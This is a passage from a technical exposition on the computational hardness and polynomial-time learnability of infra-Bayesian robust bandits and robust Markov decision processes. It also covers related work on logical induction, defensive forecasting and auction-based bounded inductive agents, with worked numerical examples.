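To make this total large, the learner should divide the towns into senders and receivers. A shipment from one sender to another adds nothing, because it reduces one town's net loss by as much as it increases the other's. If k roads connect senders to receivers, the best plan for that division ships 1/√k along each of them, for a total of 2√k. This total grows with k, so the learner again has to find the largest cut. With five towns in a ring, a division with four roads between senders and receivers gives a total of 4, and one with two gives 2.83.

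### Equations that multiply the arm by the outcome

In the linear case, each equation adds a multiple of the arm to a multiple of the outcome. Kosoy and Pathak keep both balls but let the equations contain products of an arm coordinate, an outcome coordinate and a parameter of the hypothesis. These equations are *trilinear*, meaning linear in each of the three separately.

This allows a chain of multiplications. One equation can set the outcome coordinate y₁ equal to the arm coordinate x₁, a second can set y₂ = x₂ · y₁, and a third can set y₃ = x₃ · y₂. If the reward is y₃, the learner has to maximise x₁ · x₂ · x₃. With more coordinates, the reward can be a sum of many such products.

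Kosoy and Pathak choose a sum whose maximum determines the size of the largest *clique* (a group of people who all know one another) in a network of acquaintances. Finding this size is NP-hard. Their proof relies on a theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus. If we divide one unit of weight among the people, multiply the weights of each acquainted pair, and add up the products, the highest possible total is ½(1 − 1/ω), where ω is the size of the largest clique. When ω is four, giving each clique member a quarter of the weight reaches this maximum, since the six pairs contribute 6 · 1/16 = 0.375.

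In this construction, the equations allow only one average outcome for each arm, so the adversary has no real choice. Every hypothesis in the class allows the same average outcomes, so the learner has nothing to learn. Planning is hard only because maximising this kind of polynomial over a ball is hard. The regret theorem in Kosoy's 2024 thesis still covers the class, because it allows the equations to depend on the arm in any continuous way.

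### How a fast learner would make planning fast

A planner that knows the hypothesis could use a fast learner to find a nearly optimal arm. The planner simulates the learner and plays the adversary, answering each arm with its worst allowed outcome. In the constructions above, this outcome is easy to compute to any precision the planner needs. A learner with low regret must play nearly optimal arms in most rounds, so after enough rounds the planner can stop and use the arm from a randomly chosen round.

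Suppose the learner's regret is at most 100 · √T and the planner wants an arm within 0.01 of the best. Kosoy and Pathak's formula gives

T = (6 · 100 / 0.01)² = 3.6 billion rounds.

The learner then loses at most 0.0017 a round on average, so it can choose an arm more than 0.01 below the best in at most a sixth of the rounds. The proof also allows for small errors in computing the worst outcomes, which raises this limit to a third.

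The argument depends on the strict standard of efficiency, which keeps the number of simulated rounds polynomial. The planner could not use a learner that made no progress for 2ⁿ rounds, because simulating that many rounds would take exponential time.

An efficient learner for any of the three NP-hard variants would therefore let randomised algorithms solve every NP problem in polynomial time. If the learner were deterministic, P would equal NP.

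### Easy planning with hard learning

Learning can be slow even when planning is fast. Kosoy and Pathak show this with a game about n people, in which each arm and each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k people. Each round, the outcome gives every pair of people a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average score of the pairs in the chosen group. Under hypothesis U, every pair within group U scores 1, and the adversary may choose the scores of all other pairs.

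Planning is trivial because a player who knows U can choose U and guarantee a reward of 1. Other groups guarantee less. If k = 10, a group that shares five members with U contains 10 of U's 45 pairs, so it guarantees 10/45, or about 0.22.

Now suppose the adversary takes a network of acquaintances and shows the same outcome every round, scoring 1 for each pair who know each other and 0 for every other pair. If the network has a clique of size k, this outcome is consistent with the hypothesis that names the clique, so a learner with low regret must earn almost 1 per round. Only a clique earns 1. When k is 10, any other group of ten has at least one pair of strangers and earns at most 44/45. The learner therefore has to find a clique within polynomially many rounds, although 50 people form about 10 billion groups of ten.

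The learner sees the whole network in the first round, and later rounds add no information. The opponent makes the same move every round, and the learner's only difficulty is computational.

The result assumes that NP ≠ RP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and has a limited chance of wrongly answering "no". An algorithm that ran the learner and checked every group it proposed would qualify, since it could miss a clique but never report a false one. For learners that use no randomness, the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP is enough.

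This game is further from the ball case than the other constructions are. It has exponentially many arms and hypotheses, its outcomes form a polytope, and its reward multiplies the arm by the outcome. It leaves open whether a fast planner would be enough in problems closer to the ball case. Kosoy and Pathak also ask which natural subroutines, in addition to a planner, would make efficient learning possible.

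### Adversaries that link one state to another

Planning in a robust Markov decision process is easy when the adversary chooses independently in each state, because the planner can work backwards. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that without this independence, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a short proof of NP-hardness, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home using only the roads provided. The towns are the states, and the agent has no decisions to make. The adversary chooses the probability of moving along each road, and the agent earns 1 whenever the traveller is at home. Rewards lose value over time, say by 10% a step, so the adversary wants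 to delay each return.

One rule links the towns. The probabilities of arriving at each town, added up over all the towns the traveller might come from, must equal 1. In the long run, the traveller then spends equal time in every town it keeps visiting, so with five towns it returns home every five steps or sooner on average. The lowest possible value is

1 / (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 2.44,

and the adversary achieves it only if every return takes exactly five steps. Returning after three or seven steps with equal chance also averages five, but is worth 2.52, because the early returns gain more than the late ones lose. A value of 2.44 is therefore possible only if the map has a round trip through all five towns. Anyone who could compute the worst case quickly could solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

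*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that planning can be NP-hard even when the adversary chooses between only two environments, as in the example of COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The proof applies to policies that don't randomise and that depend only on the current state and the time. Evaluating such a policy is easy because there are only two environments to check, but the number of policies grows exponentially.

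Independence between states is also close to the weakest assumption that makes working backwards possible. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, working backwards is possible only for sets of environments with this property. Even with independence, some exact questions remain hard. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) studies processes that continue forever, with rewards that lose value by a fixed factor each step. If the adversary chooses independently for every state and action, there is a polynomial-time algorithm for each fixed factor. An algorithm that stayed polynomial for all factors would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, in which two players move a token around a network forever.

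If the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state can depend on one another, the best policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the best probability for one action is √3 − 1, about 0.732. This number is irrational, so a program can't write it out exactly as a fraction or a decimal, and Suilen and Pérez can't use the simple method of guessing a policy and checking it. They prove only that a program can decide whether some policy reaches a given value using polynomial memory, which may still take exponential time.

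### Easy instances and approximate answers

Typical instances of these problems may be much easier than the worst ones. Suppose the guests at the party belong to two clans, and enemies are always from different clans. The host can put one guest in the first room, that guest's enemies in the second, their enemies in the first, and so on. This quickly separates every pair of enemies, however large the party.

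Fast methods can also give good approximate answers. Assigning guests to rooms by coin toss separates half of the pairs of enemies on average, and a known polynomial-time method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. Kosoy and Pathak's proofs rule out fast learners whose average loss shrinks to zero at a guaranteed rate, but not fast learners whose average loss stays at a small constant. In their party bandit with 1,000 pairs of enemies, the values of any two arms differ by less than 0.00013, so a learner loses little whichever arm it picks. The difference is this small partly because of the factor 1/4m in the hypothesis, and a larger factor would spread the values further apart.

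For robust processes with links between states, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) describes an efficient approximate method from Wiesemann and colleagues' paper. Conversely, an algorithm with a polynomial-time guarantee can still fail on large problems. Suilen and Pérez's algorithm solved a problem with 10,000 states in about six and a half minutes but ran out of memory on one with 160,000.

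Researchers can also exclude contrived instances by restricting the adversary. A *smoothed* adversary can't make any outcome more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under some reference distribution. The distributions that obey this limit form a credal set. Kosoy and Pathak cite work in which learners do well against such adversaries in polynomial time, given a subroutine that optimises over the hypotheses. Those learners know the credal set in advance, but a robust bandit learner has to discover it.

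### A conjecture about affine logic

Kosoy has also suggested that one kind of infra-Bayesian reasoning might be easier than its classical counterpart. In infra-Bayesian logic, a statement corresponds to a set of probability distributions. "A and B" corresponds to the overlap of two sets, and "A or B" to the smallest permitted set that contains both. A theory is a list of claims that one statement implies another, and it is consistent if some choice of sets makes every claim true.

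Checking consistency is NP-hard for ordinary logic. Kosoy conjectured that the same check takes polynomial time for *affine* sets, each of which contains all the distributions that satisfy some list of linear equations.

Part of the appeal is that "or" no longer divides a problem into separate cases. Consider three different lines, A, B and C, through one point in a plane. "B or C" means the smallest flat set that contains B and C, which is the whole plane, so A implies "B or C". But A meets B and C only at that one point, so a reasoner can't work through A by treating B and C as separate cases.

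As evidence, Kosoy proposed a fast test for a similar logic in which statements correspond to flat subspaces through the origin, such as lines and planes. The test replaces each subspace with a number between 0 and 1, its dimension as a fraction of the whole space's dimension. These numbers must obey simple rules, such as

size of (A and B) + size of (A or B) = size of A + size of B.

For two different lines through the origin of a plane, this gives 0 + 1 = ½ + ½. A program can check in polynomial time whether any numbers satisfy all the rules. Kosoy conjectured that a theory is consistent exactly when such numbers exist.

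*On the consistency problem for modular lattices and related structures* (Herrmann, Tsukamoto and Ziegler, 2016) had already proved that no program can decide whether a list of equations of this kind has a non-trivial solution in the subspaces of some finite-dimensional space. Kosoy's test always gives an answer, so it must be wrong for some theories.

The affine conjecture itself appears to be open. The proof for subspaces doesn't automatically carry over to sets of distributions, which have to satisfy further conditions, such as excluding negative probabilities. But the conjecture has lost its main supporting evidence, and a polynomial-time method looks unlikely because such a similar problem is undecidable.

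## A polynomial-time learner for linear robust bandits

Both planning and learning are feasible in the linear robust bandit whose sets of arms and outcomes are balls. Kosoy and Pathak's learner for this case runs in time polynomial in T and the length of the problem's description, and its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. IUCB, the 2024 algorithm for a broader class, has the same regret rate but no bound on its running time.

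As with IUCB's class, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, because the problem includes stochastic linear bandits, for which Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade proved this limit in 2008. In a stochastic linear bandit, the average reward of arm x is θ · x, where θ is a fixed list of numbers that the learner doesn't know. To write this as a robust bandit, let the outcome be the reward itself, a number y between −1 and 1, and let the hypothesis be the equation y = θ · x. The adversary may then draw every reward from the stochastic bandit's distribution, which gives the learner the same problem as the stochastic bandit.

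### Blocks and an ellipsoid

The learner needs to find out which average outcomes the true hypothesis allows for each arm. Kosoy and Pathak combine the arm x and the outcome y into one list of numbers, w = (1, x, y). The equations Cy + Bx + d = 0 then mean that w lies in a flat set through the origin, which they call L.

In the earlier disc example, the reward is y₁ + ½y₂ and the true hypothesis is y₁ = x/2. There, w is (1, x, y₁, y₂), and L contains every point whose third coordinate is half its second.

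Outcomes are noisy, so a single one gives little information about L. Algorithm 1, the first of the two, therefore plays the same arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. The adversary may change its distribution every round, but because the arm is fixed, each round's true mean satisfies the same equations, and so does the average of those means. The noise in the observed average is about 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000.

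The learner stores what it has seen as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball centred on the origin. It starts as a ball of radius 1/√n. At the start of each block, the learner treats an outcome y as possible for arm x if (1, x, y) lies inside the ellipsoid, and then proceeds as follows:

1. If some arm has no possible outcomes, it picks that arm.
2. Otherwise, it finds the lowest reward among each arm's possible outcomes and picks the arm for which this is highest.
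3. It plays the arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

In the disc example, no arm has any possible outcomes at first, because the first coordinate of w is always 1 and the starting ball's radius is much smaller than 1. Suppose the learner tries x = 1 and the adversary picks the top of the allowed line, (0.5, 0.866). Ignoring noise, the ellipsoid becomes a needle about 0.01 thick that reaches this point. The learner then tries x = −1, and the adversary again picks the top of the line. The ellipsoid now covers the points between these two, so every arm has possible outcomes. Arm x = 1 looks best, with a worst case of 0.933.

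The true worst case for x = 1 is only 0.067, but the mistake does no harm as long as the adversary stays at the top of the line, because the learner does earn 0.933 a round. If the adversary moves to the bottom, the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, so the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and lowers its estimate for x = 1 to 0.067. The learner never has to learn about parts of L that the adversary doesn't use.

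### Why enlargements are rare

The ellipsoid is the set of points w with wᵀM⁻¹w ≤ 1, where M is a matrix. The function p(x, y) is the value of wᵀM⁻¹w at w = (1, x, y). If p is 4, the ellipsoid would have to double in width to reach the point. To enlarge the ellipsoid, the learner adds wwᵀ to M, where w now contains the average outcome. This multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + p, and the determinant is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume. The learner enlarges the ellipsoid only if p is above 1, so each enlargement more than doubles the determinant.

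The determinant can't keep doubling for long. After Kosoy and Pathak rescale both balls to radius 1, w is never longer than √3, so each enlargement adds only a limited amount to M. With q coordinates in w, they show that the number of enlargements is at most

q · (4 + 2 log₂ n).

For the disc example with n = 10,000, this limit is 122 enlargements. A run of a million rounds has only 100 such blocks, so the limit doesn't help. A run of a trillion rounds with n = 100 million has 10,000 blocks and at most 228 enlargements.

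Learners for ordinary linear bandits use the same technique to recalculate their plans less often. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) traces it to a 2011 paper by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. In d dimensions, a learner that changes its policy only when the determinant doubles does so on the order of d log T times.

### The T^(2/3) bound

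The learner may do badly throughout a block that enlarges the ellipsoid, but its regret in that block is at most n times the range of the reward. There are about log n such blocks, so their total regret is at most about n log n times that range.

In the other blocks, the average outcome was already inside the ellipsoid, so the learner earned at least the worst case it had predicted for its arm. That was at least its prediction for the truly best arm, which can be only slightly too low because every point in the ellipsoid is within about 1/√n of L. The points stay this close because each enlargement pushes the ellipsoid away from L only by the noise in one average.

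Being close to L limits how bad an outcome can be. If (1, x, y) is at distance e from L, its reward is at most G · e below the true worst case for arm x, where

G = √3 · (1 + 1/S) · |b|.

Here S is the cutoff that keeps hypotheses away from tangency, and |b| measures how strongly the reward depends on the outcome. In the disc example G is about 4.2, so a point 0.01 from L is at most 0.042 worse than the true worst case. Near tangency S is small and G is large.

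The regret in such a block is therefore about n · (1/√n) = √n. There are at most T/n of these blocks, so the total regret is about

n log n + √n · (T/n) = n log n + T/√n.

The first term grows with the block length n, and the second shrinks. If we ignore the logarithm, the two terms are equal at n = T^(2/3), which gives a regret of order T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000, both terms are 10,000 at n = 10,000, compared with 100 and 100,000 at n = 100, and 250,000 and 2,000 at n = 250,000.

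### Ending a block early

Algorithm 1 plays the same arm for the whole block, which wastes time if the first few outcomes are already strongly inconsistent with the ellipsoid. Algorithm 2 ends the block as soon as it has enough evidence, which reduces the regret to √T.

Kosoy and Pathak disclose at the end of their paper that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, with some help from GPT models in finding relevant literature. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T.

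Algorithm 2 replaces the ellipsoid's hard boundary with a penalty. Instead of ignoring outcomes outside the ellipsoid, it gives each arm the score

U(x) = the minimum, over all outcomes y, of [reward(x, y) + λ · p(x, y)],

and plays the arm with the highest score. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An outcome unlike anything the learner has seen has a large p, so the penalty raises its total and it rarely determines the minimum. Unfamiliar arms therefore score highly, and the learner doesn't need a separate rule for trying them.

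During a block, the learner recalculates the average outcome after every round. It ends the block once

(number of rounds in the block) × p(x, average outcome) ≥ 1.

The block lasts four rounds if p is 0.25 and 10,000 rounds if p is 0.0001. The learner then multiplies wwᵀ by the length of the block, because a longer average is more reliable, and adds the result to M.

Blocks become longer as the learner gathers evidence. Suppose it keeps playing one arm and the average outcome never changes. M starts as the identity matrix, so p is at least 1 and the first block ends after one round. The next blocks last 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds, and after 20 blocks the learner has played more than a million rounds. A new arm, or a new response from the adversary, makes p larger and can end a block quickly. Every completed block at least doubles the determinant of M, so at most about q log T blocks can be completed.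 In the disc example, a million rounds contain at most 79 blocks, including an unfinished one at the end.

### Why the penalty gives √T

With high probability, the reward of any outcome is at most c · √p below the true worst case for its arm, where c depends on G, the dimensions and the logarithm of T. This combines the two earlier facts, that distance from L limits the loss and that p limits the distance from L. For every λ above 0,

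c · √p ≤ λ · p + c²/(4λ),

because the right side minus the left side is a square. The penalty therefore makes up for almost all of the possible shortfall, and every arm's score is at least its true worst case minus c²/(4λ). The arm with the highest score must score at least V\* − c²/(4λ), where V\* is the best guaranteed reward per round.

That arm's score is also no higher than reward + λ · p for the average outcome the learner actually sees. Putting these together, a block of m rounds has a regret of at most

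λ · m · p + m · c²/(4λ).

The stopping rule depends on m · p, which the learner can calculate as it plays. Before the last round of a block, m · p is below 1, and one more outcome can add at most 3, so the first term is at most 4λ however long the block is. The second term sums to c²T/(4λ) over all blocks. With about log T blocks, the regret is on the order of λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ = √T makes both terms about √T, ignoring the log factor.

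Algorithm 1 can incur a loss in all n rounds of an informative block, however large the disagreement is. In Algorithm 2, a block lasts only a few rounds if the disagreement is large.

### Choosing an arm in polynomial time

Most of the work in each round is simple matrix arithmetic, which takes polynomial time. The difficult step is finding the arm with the highest score, which the learner has to do at the start of a block. Each score is a minimum over infinitely many outcomes, so the learner has to maximize a minimum.

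Kosoy and Pathak turn it into a single maximum using duality, which replaces a minimisation with a maximisation that has the same answer. They rewrite the penalty with an extra list of numbers z:

λ · p = the maximum over z of [z · w − zᵀMz/(4λ)].

For example, if w is the single number 3 and M and λ are both 1, then p is 9. The expression in brackets is 3z − z²/4, which is largest at z = 6, where it is also 9.

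For a fixed z, the expression to be minimised is now linear in the outcome y, so its minimum over a ball has a simple formula. If the outcome contributes g · y and the ball has radius 1, the worst outcome points directly away from g, and the minimum is minus the length of g. Sion's minimax theorem allows us to swap the minimum over outcomes and the maximum over z. The learner can then replace the minimum with its formula, leaving only a maximum over x and z together.

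The function being maximized still contains the product of x and part of z, so it can have several peaks. Even when x and z are single numbers between −1 and 1, x · z has one peak where both are 1 and another where both are −1. In a more complicated case, ordinary hill climbing could stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

Kosoy and Pathak write the problem as a quadratic programme, in which the objective and constraints multiply at most two unknowns together. They use a theorem from Bienstock's *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (2014), which applies to programmes with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, at least one of which defines an ellipsoid. The theorem gives a solution that is within ε of the best value and violates each constraint by at most ε, in time polynomial in the size of the programme and log(1/ε). Each extra decimal place of accuracy therefore adds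 only a moderate amount of work.

Bienstock's method repeatedly tests whether the objective can reach a given value, narrowing the range that contains the optimum. It turns each test into a system of quadratic equations on a sphere. Alexander Barvinok had shown how to decide in polynomial time whether such a system has a solution, if the number of equations is fixed. Barvinok's method doesn't produce the solution, so Bienstock recovers it one coordinate at a time. Barvinok's method also assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but Bienstock needs only approximate answers and expects that adapting it to ordinary computers will be straightforward.

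Bienstock's theorem requires a fixed number of constraints, and Algorithm 2's programme meets this requirement because its arms form a ball. One quadratic inequality describes the whole ball, so the programme has six constraints in any dimension. A cube needs two linear inequalities per dimension, or 100 in 50 dimensions, so the theorem would not apply. Bienstock notes that minimising a quadratic function over a ball is easy, but becomes NP-hard once the problem can include any number of linear constraints.

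Kosoy and Pathak's learner needs only an approximate solution. It chooses an arm whose score is within 1/T of the highest, which adds at most 1 to the regret over all T rounds. Kosoy and Pathak also make Algorithm 1 run in polynomial time. Its hard boundary makes this harder, because the best z may be infinitely far away if the ellipsoid only just touches the set of outcomes. They avoid this by doubling the width of the ellipsoid when calculating scores, which doubles the T/√n term in the regret.

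Kosoy and Pathak don't work out the exponent of the polynomial. In the disc example, Algorithm 2 has to choose an arm at most 79 times in a million rounds, but we can't tell from the theorem whether each choice would take a second or a year.

### How large the regret bound is

For T = 1,000,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Without constants and logarithms, that is an average loss of 0.01 a round for Algorithm 1 and 0.001 for Algorithm 2. The omitted factors are large, however. The full bound for Algorithm 2 is on the order of

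[q + (1 + 1/S)² · |b|² · q · d_D] · √T,

apart from logarithms and a term that shrinks as T grows. Here d_D is the dimension of the outcomes, d_X is the dimension of the arms, and q = 1 + d_X + d_D. With ten dimensions each for arms and outcomes, q · d_D is 210, and with twenty each it is 820. Lowering S from 1 to 0.1 raises (1 + 1/S)² from 4 to 121.

For a stochastic linear bandit in D dimensions, the outcome is a single number, so the learner's regret bound grows as D√T. This is the best possible order for such bandits in general, according to Kosoy's thesis. IUCB's bound for the same problem grows as D²√T, according to the 2025 journal version of Kosoy's work, so the learner with a guaranteed running time also has the better regret bound on this problem.

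The explicit constants in the proofs matter more at realistic values of T. In the simplest case, arms and outcomes are single numbers between −1 and 1, the reward equals the outcome, and S = 1. No learner can then lose more than 2 million in a million rounds, but the bound is about 9 million for Algorithm 1 and about 80 million for Algorithm 2, so neither rules out the worst possible performance. Algorithm 1's bound becomes informative only after about 220 million rounds, and Algorithm 2's after about 13 billion. Algorithm 2's bound starts out larger because it contains c², which is more than 300,000 here, while Algorithm 1's contains a number about the size of c. Both algorithms may do much better in practice than the proofs guarantee.

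Part of the difference comes from setting λ to √T, which doesn't require the learner to know S. The proof also works for other values, so a learner that knew S could make λ proportional to c · √T, and the regret would then grow with c rather than c². In the simplest case, the bound would fall to about 9 million for a million rounds and become informative after about 40 million rounds.

### Which problems the theorem covers

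The theorem applies only to problems that start afresh each round, so it doesn't cover the tiger example, in which one year's choice affects every later year. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds cover problems with states, like this one, but they don't include a bound on running time.

The reward also has to be linear in the arm and the outcome, which excludes even Kosoy's simplified example of traffic lights, where the reward is minus the drivers' total waiting time. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 30, half the drivers meet a red light and wait 15 seconds on average, so the average wait across all drivers is 7.5 seconds. If the red light lasts 60 seconds and the green still lasts 30, the average wait rises to 20 seconds. Doubling the red light's duration more than doubles the wait, so the reward isn't linear.

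The shapes don't fit either, because each light has its own shortest and longest duration, so the possible settings form a box. The possible choices also form a box in another of Kosoy's examples, where a doctor chooses the doses of several drugs each month, each between zero and a maximum. The patient may have any combination of three symptoms, so there are eight possible outcomes, and their probabilities form a simplex. The polynomial-time theorem covers neither example, although IUCB's regret bound covers both.

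The learner needs the number of rounds, T, in advance because it uses T to set λ. The cutoff S must be above zero. Kosoy and Pathak include S in the description of the problem, although Algorithm 2 never uses it. They require 1/S to be a whole number written in tally marks, so a problem with S = 1/1,000 has a description at least 1,000 symbols long. If they allowed binary notation, about 50 digits could specify a cutoff of 1/2⁵⁰. The factor (1 + 1/S)² in the regret bound would then be about 2¹⁰⁰, which is exponential in the length of the description, and the bound would no longer meet their standard for an efficient learner.

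## Weaker versions of logical induction with known running times

Kosoy and Pathak obtained a polynomial-time infra-Bayesian learner by narrowing the problem to linear equations and balls. Researchers have also narrowed logical induction. No logical inductor runs in polynomial time, so a method that does must give up part of the criterion. The time saved depends on which part it gives up, because LIA spends time separately on running the traders, searching for prices, and checking which worlds are plausible.

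### Fewer or faster traders

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their construction also works with linear-time traders, although the resulting market has weaker properties. For example, the market is guaranteed to learn only those series of theorems that, roughly, a linear-time program can write out and bet on.

This greatly reduces the computation needed to run the traders. LIA's list includes time limits of n², n³ and every higher power, while the shorter list needs only limits such as 5n or 100n, and its designer can introduce the larger ones as slowly as they like. But on a day with 20 sentences, MarketMaker would still have about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices to try, and Budgeter would still have to solve a satisfiability problem.

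A designer could also stop at a fixed, finite list of traders. LIA's budgets would still limit how much each trader on the list could earn. The forum commenter IAFF User 240 objects that the theorems about logical inductors rely on the inductor resisting every efficient trader, so anyone who stops early has to work out again which properties survive, and only finitely many of the infinitely many would.

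The 2016 paper suggests combining very fast traders with gradient descent for the prices, but there seems to be no published test of the combination. The details would matter, because a simple adjustment rule can move prices away from the solution. Suppose that the mixture of traders buys p_B − ½ shares of sentence A and ½ − p_A shares of sentence B, where p_A and p_B are the prices. It stops trading only when both prices are 50 cents. The obvious method is to raise the price of whatever the mixture buys and lower the price of whatever it sells. If each adjustment is a tenth of the order, prices that start 10 cents from the solution spiral outwards, and after 200 adjustments they are 27 cents away.

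Gradient descent on the mixture's maximum possible gain works better. In this example, that gain is half the sum of the two prices' distances from 50 cents, so reducing it moves the prices toward the solution, where both are 50 cents. For other mixtures, the maximum gain has local minima that aren't solutions, and the descent would get stuck there. MarketMaker's search is PPAD-hard, so probably no method finds the prices quickly for every mixture.

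### Setting one price at a time

The search is easy when there is only one price to set. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer used this fact in 2005 in a method called defensive forecasting. In each round, an opponent announces a continuous rule S(p) for how many shares in a yes-or-no event it will buy at price p. The forecaster then picks p as follows:

- If S(0) is zero or negative, it picks 0. The opponent isn't buying, and selling at 0 can't make a profit.
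- If S(1) is zero or positive, it picks 1, where buying can't make a profit.
- Otherwise the opponent buys at 0 and sells at 1, so S crosses zero somewhere in between. The forecaster halves the interval repeatedly, keeping the half that contains the crossing.

Thirty halvings locate the price to within a billionth.

The forecaster can also invent the opponent, choosing one whose failure to profit makes the forecasts accurate. Suppose there are k tests, each with a weight fⱼ(p) between 0 and 1 that changes continuously with the forecast. One test might give weight only to forecasts near 30%. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let Eⱼ be the running total of fⱼ(p) · (y − p). A forecaster that does well on the test keeps Eⱼ close to zero. The imaginary opponent buys S(p) = E₁f₁(p) + … + E_k f_k(p) shares. After each round,

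new sum of Eⱼ² = old sum of Eⱼ² + 2 · S(p) · (y − p) + sum of fⱼ(p)² · (y − p)².

The choice of p ensures that the middle term is never positive, apart from a tiny rounding error, and the last term is at most k, so no Eⱼ can exceed √(kT) after T rounds. With 10 tests and 100,000 rounds, the average error on every test is at most 0.01, and each forecast takes about 300 evaluations of the test weights.

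This doesn't contradict Hazan and Kakade's result that weak calibration is hard, because their forecaster has to set probabilities for many outcomes at once. A market could avoid some of that difficulty by pricing sentences one at a time. With 20 sentences and 30 halvings each, it would evaluate orders 600 times a day instead of searching 10⁴⁰ lists of prices. However, a trader's order for one sentence could then depend only on prices already posted that day, not on later ones. The orders that make MarketMaker's search PPAD-hard violate this restriction, because they encode a game in which each player's best move depends on the other's. Setting many prices together can still take little computation if every local minimum in the search is also a global minimum, as in Appel and Kosoy's market.

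Defensive forecasting also has the advantage that the forecaster learns each outcome before the next round, whereas a mathematical conjecture may stay unresolved for centuries. While bets are open, a market has to limit the traders' losses in every plausible world, which brings back the satisfiability problem.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

Prompt feedback is also essential to Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, who replace prices for sentences with decisions. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and learns nothing about what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also announces an estimate of the reward it will get. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

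- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. In the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis, the total shortfall of rewards below promises on those tests must grow without limit.

An agent could satisfy the first condition by always estimating zero, but then almost every hypothesis would promise more, and the agent would need evidence against all of them. To satisfy both conditions, it has to raise its estimates to match every promise that holds up and then earn what it estimates.

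Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, and every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and another pays a remote binary digit of π, a new one each round, which the agent can't compute in time. The "safe" hypothesis recommends the fixed payment and promises 0.6, while the "digit" hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9. Both hypotheses start with a wealth of 1 and get an allowance of 0.01 a round. Ties go to the safe hypothesis.

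| Round | Safe bid | Digit bid | Reward | Safe wealth afterwards | Digit wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 (digit) | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.60 (safe) | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| 52 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 (digit) | 1.52 | 0.01 |

After its failure in round 1, the digit hypothesis needs 50 rounds of allowance before it can outbid the safe one. If the digit in round 52 were 1 instead of 0, the digit hypothesis's wealth would rise to 1.01 and it could bid 0.9 again. But it must bid more than 0.6 to win a round, and the reward averages 0.5, so it loses at least 0.1 on average each time it wins the bidding and can do so in only about one round in ten. In the actual construction, the allowances shrink over time, so the share of rounds spent testing hypotheses this way falls to zero. The allowances still add up to infinity, so the tests never stop.

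Larger allowances let hypotheses far down the list outbid others sooner, but they loosen the limit on overestimation. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, as one option, giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n. They prove that the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance paid out, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 a round. But hypothesis 1,000 receives a millionth as much as hypothesis 1. If another hypothesis keeps bidding 0.6, hypothesis 1,000 needs about 10^260,000 rounds to save enough to outbid it. An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets the conditions of the proof. It shortens the wait to about 90 billion rounds but raises the limit on overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.0033 a round.

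### The agent's running time

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if every hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs only on the order of g(t) · q(t) steps, where q can be almost any quickly computable function that grows without limit, however slowly. For hypotheses that take linear time, q(t) could be log₂ log₂ t, which is only about 4 after a million rounds.

The overhead is low because the agent adds hypotheses very slowly. The function q must be at least the number of hypotheses in use multiplied by the largest constant factor in their running times. An agent with q = 4 after a million rounds would therefore be using at most about four hypotheses.

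The agent can't be quite as fast as its hypotheses. If it were, one hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option from the one the agent chooses, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would fail the coverage condition. The theorem assumes that the agent infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. The argument is much like the one about sentences that refer to their own prices, but here avoiding the problem only multiplies the running time by q. The agent has to find the highest bid in an auction rather than a fixed point, and it doesn't have to check plausible worlds because rewards are immediate.

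The agent is then guaranteed a good average reward in the limit. If a fast program can repeatedly pick out an option and prove a lower bound on its reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those bounds. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to any program as fast as the agent, so an agent choosing between a digit of π and a fixed reward of 0.4 learns to take the digit.

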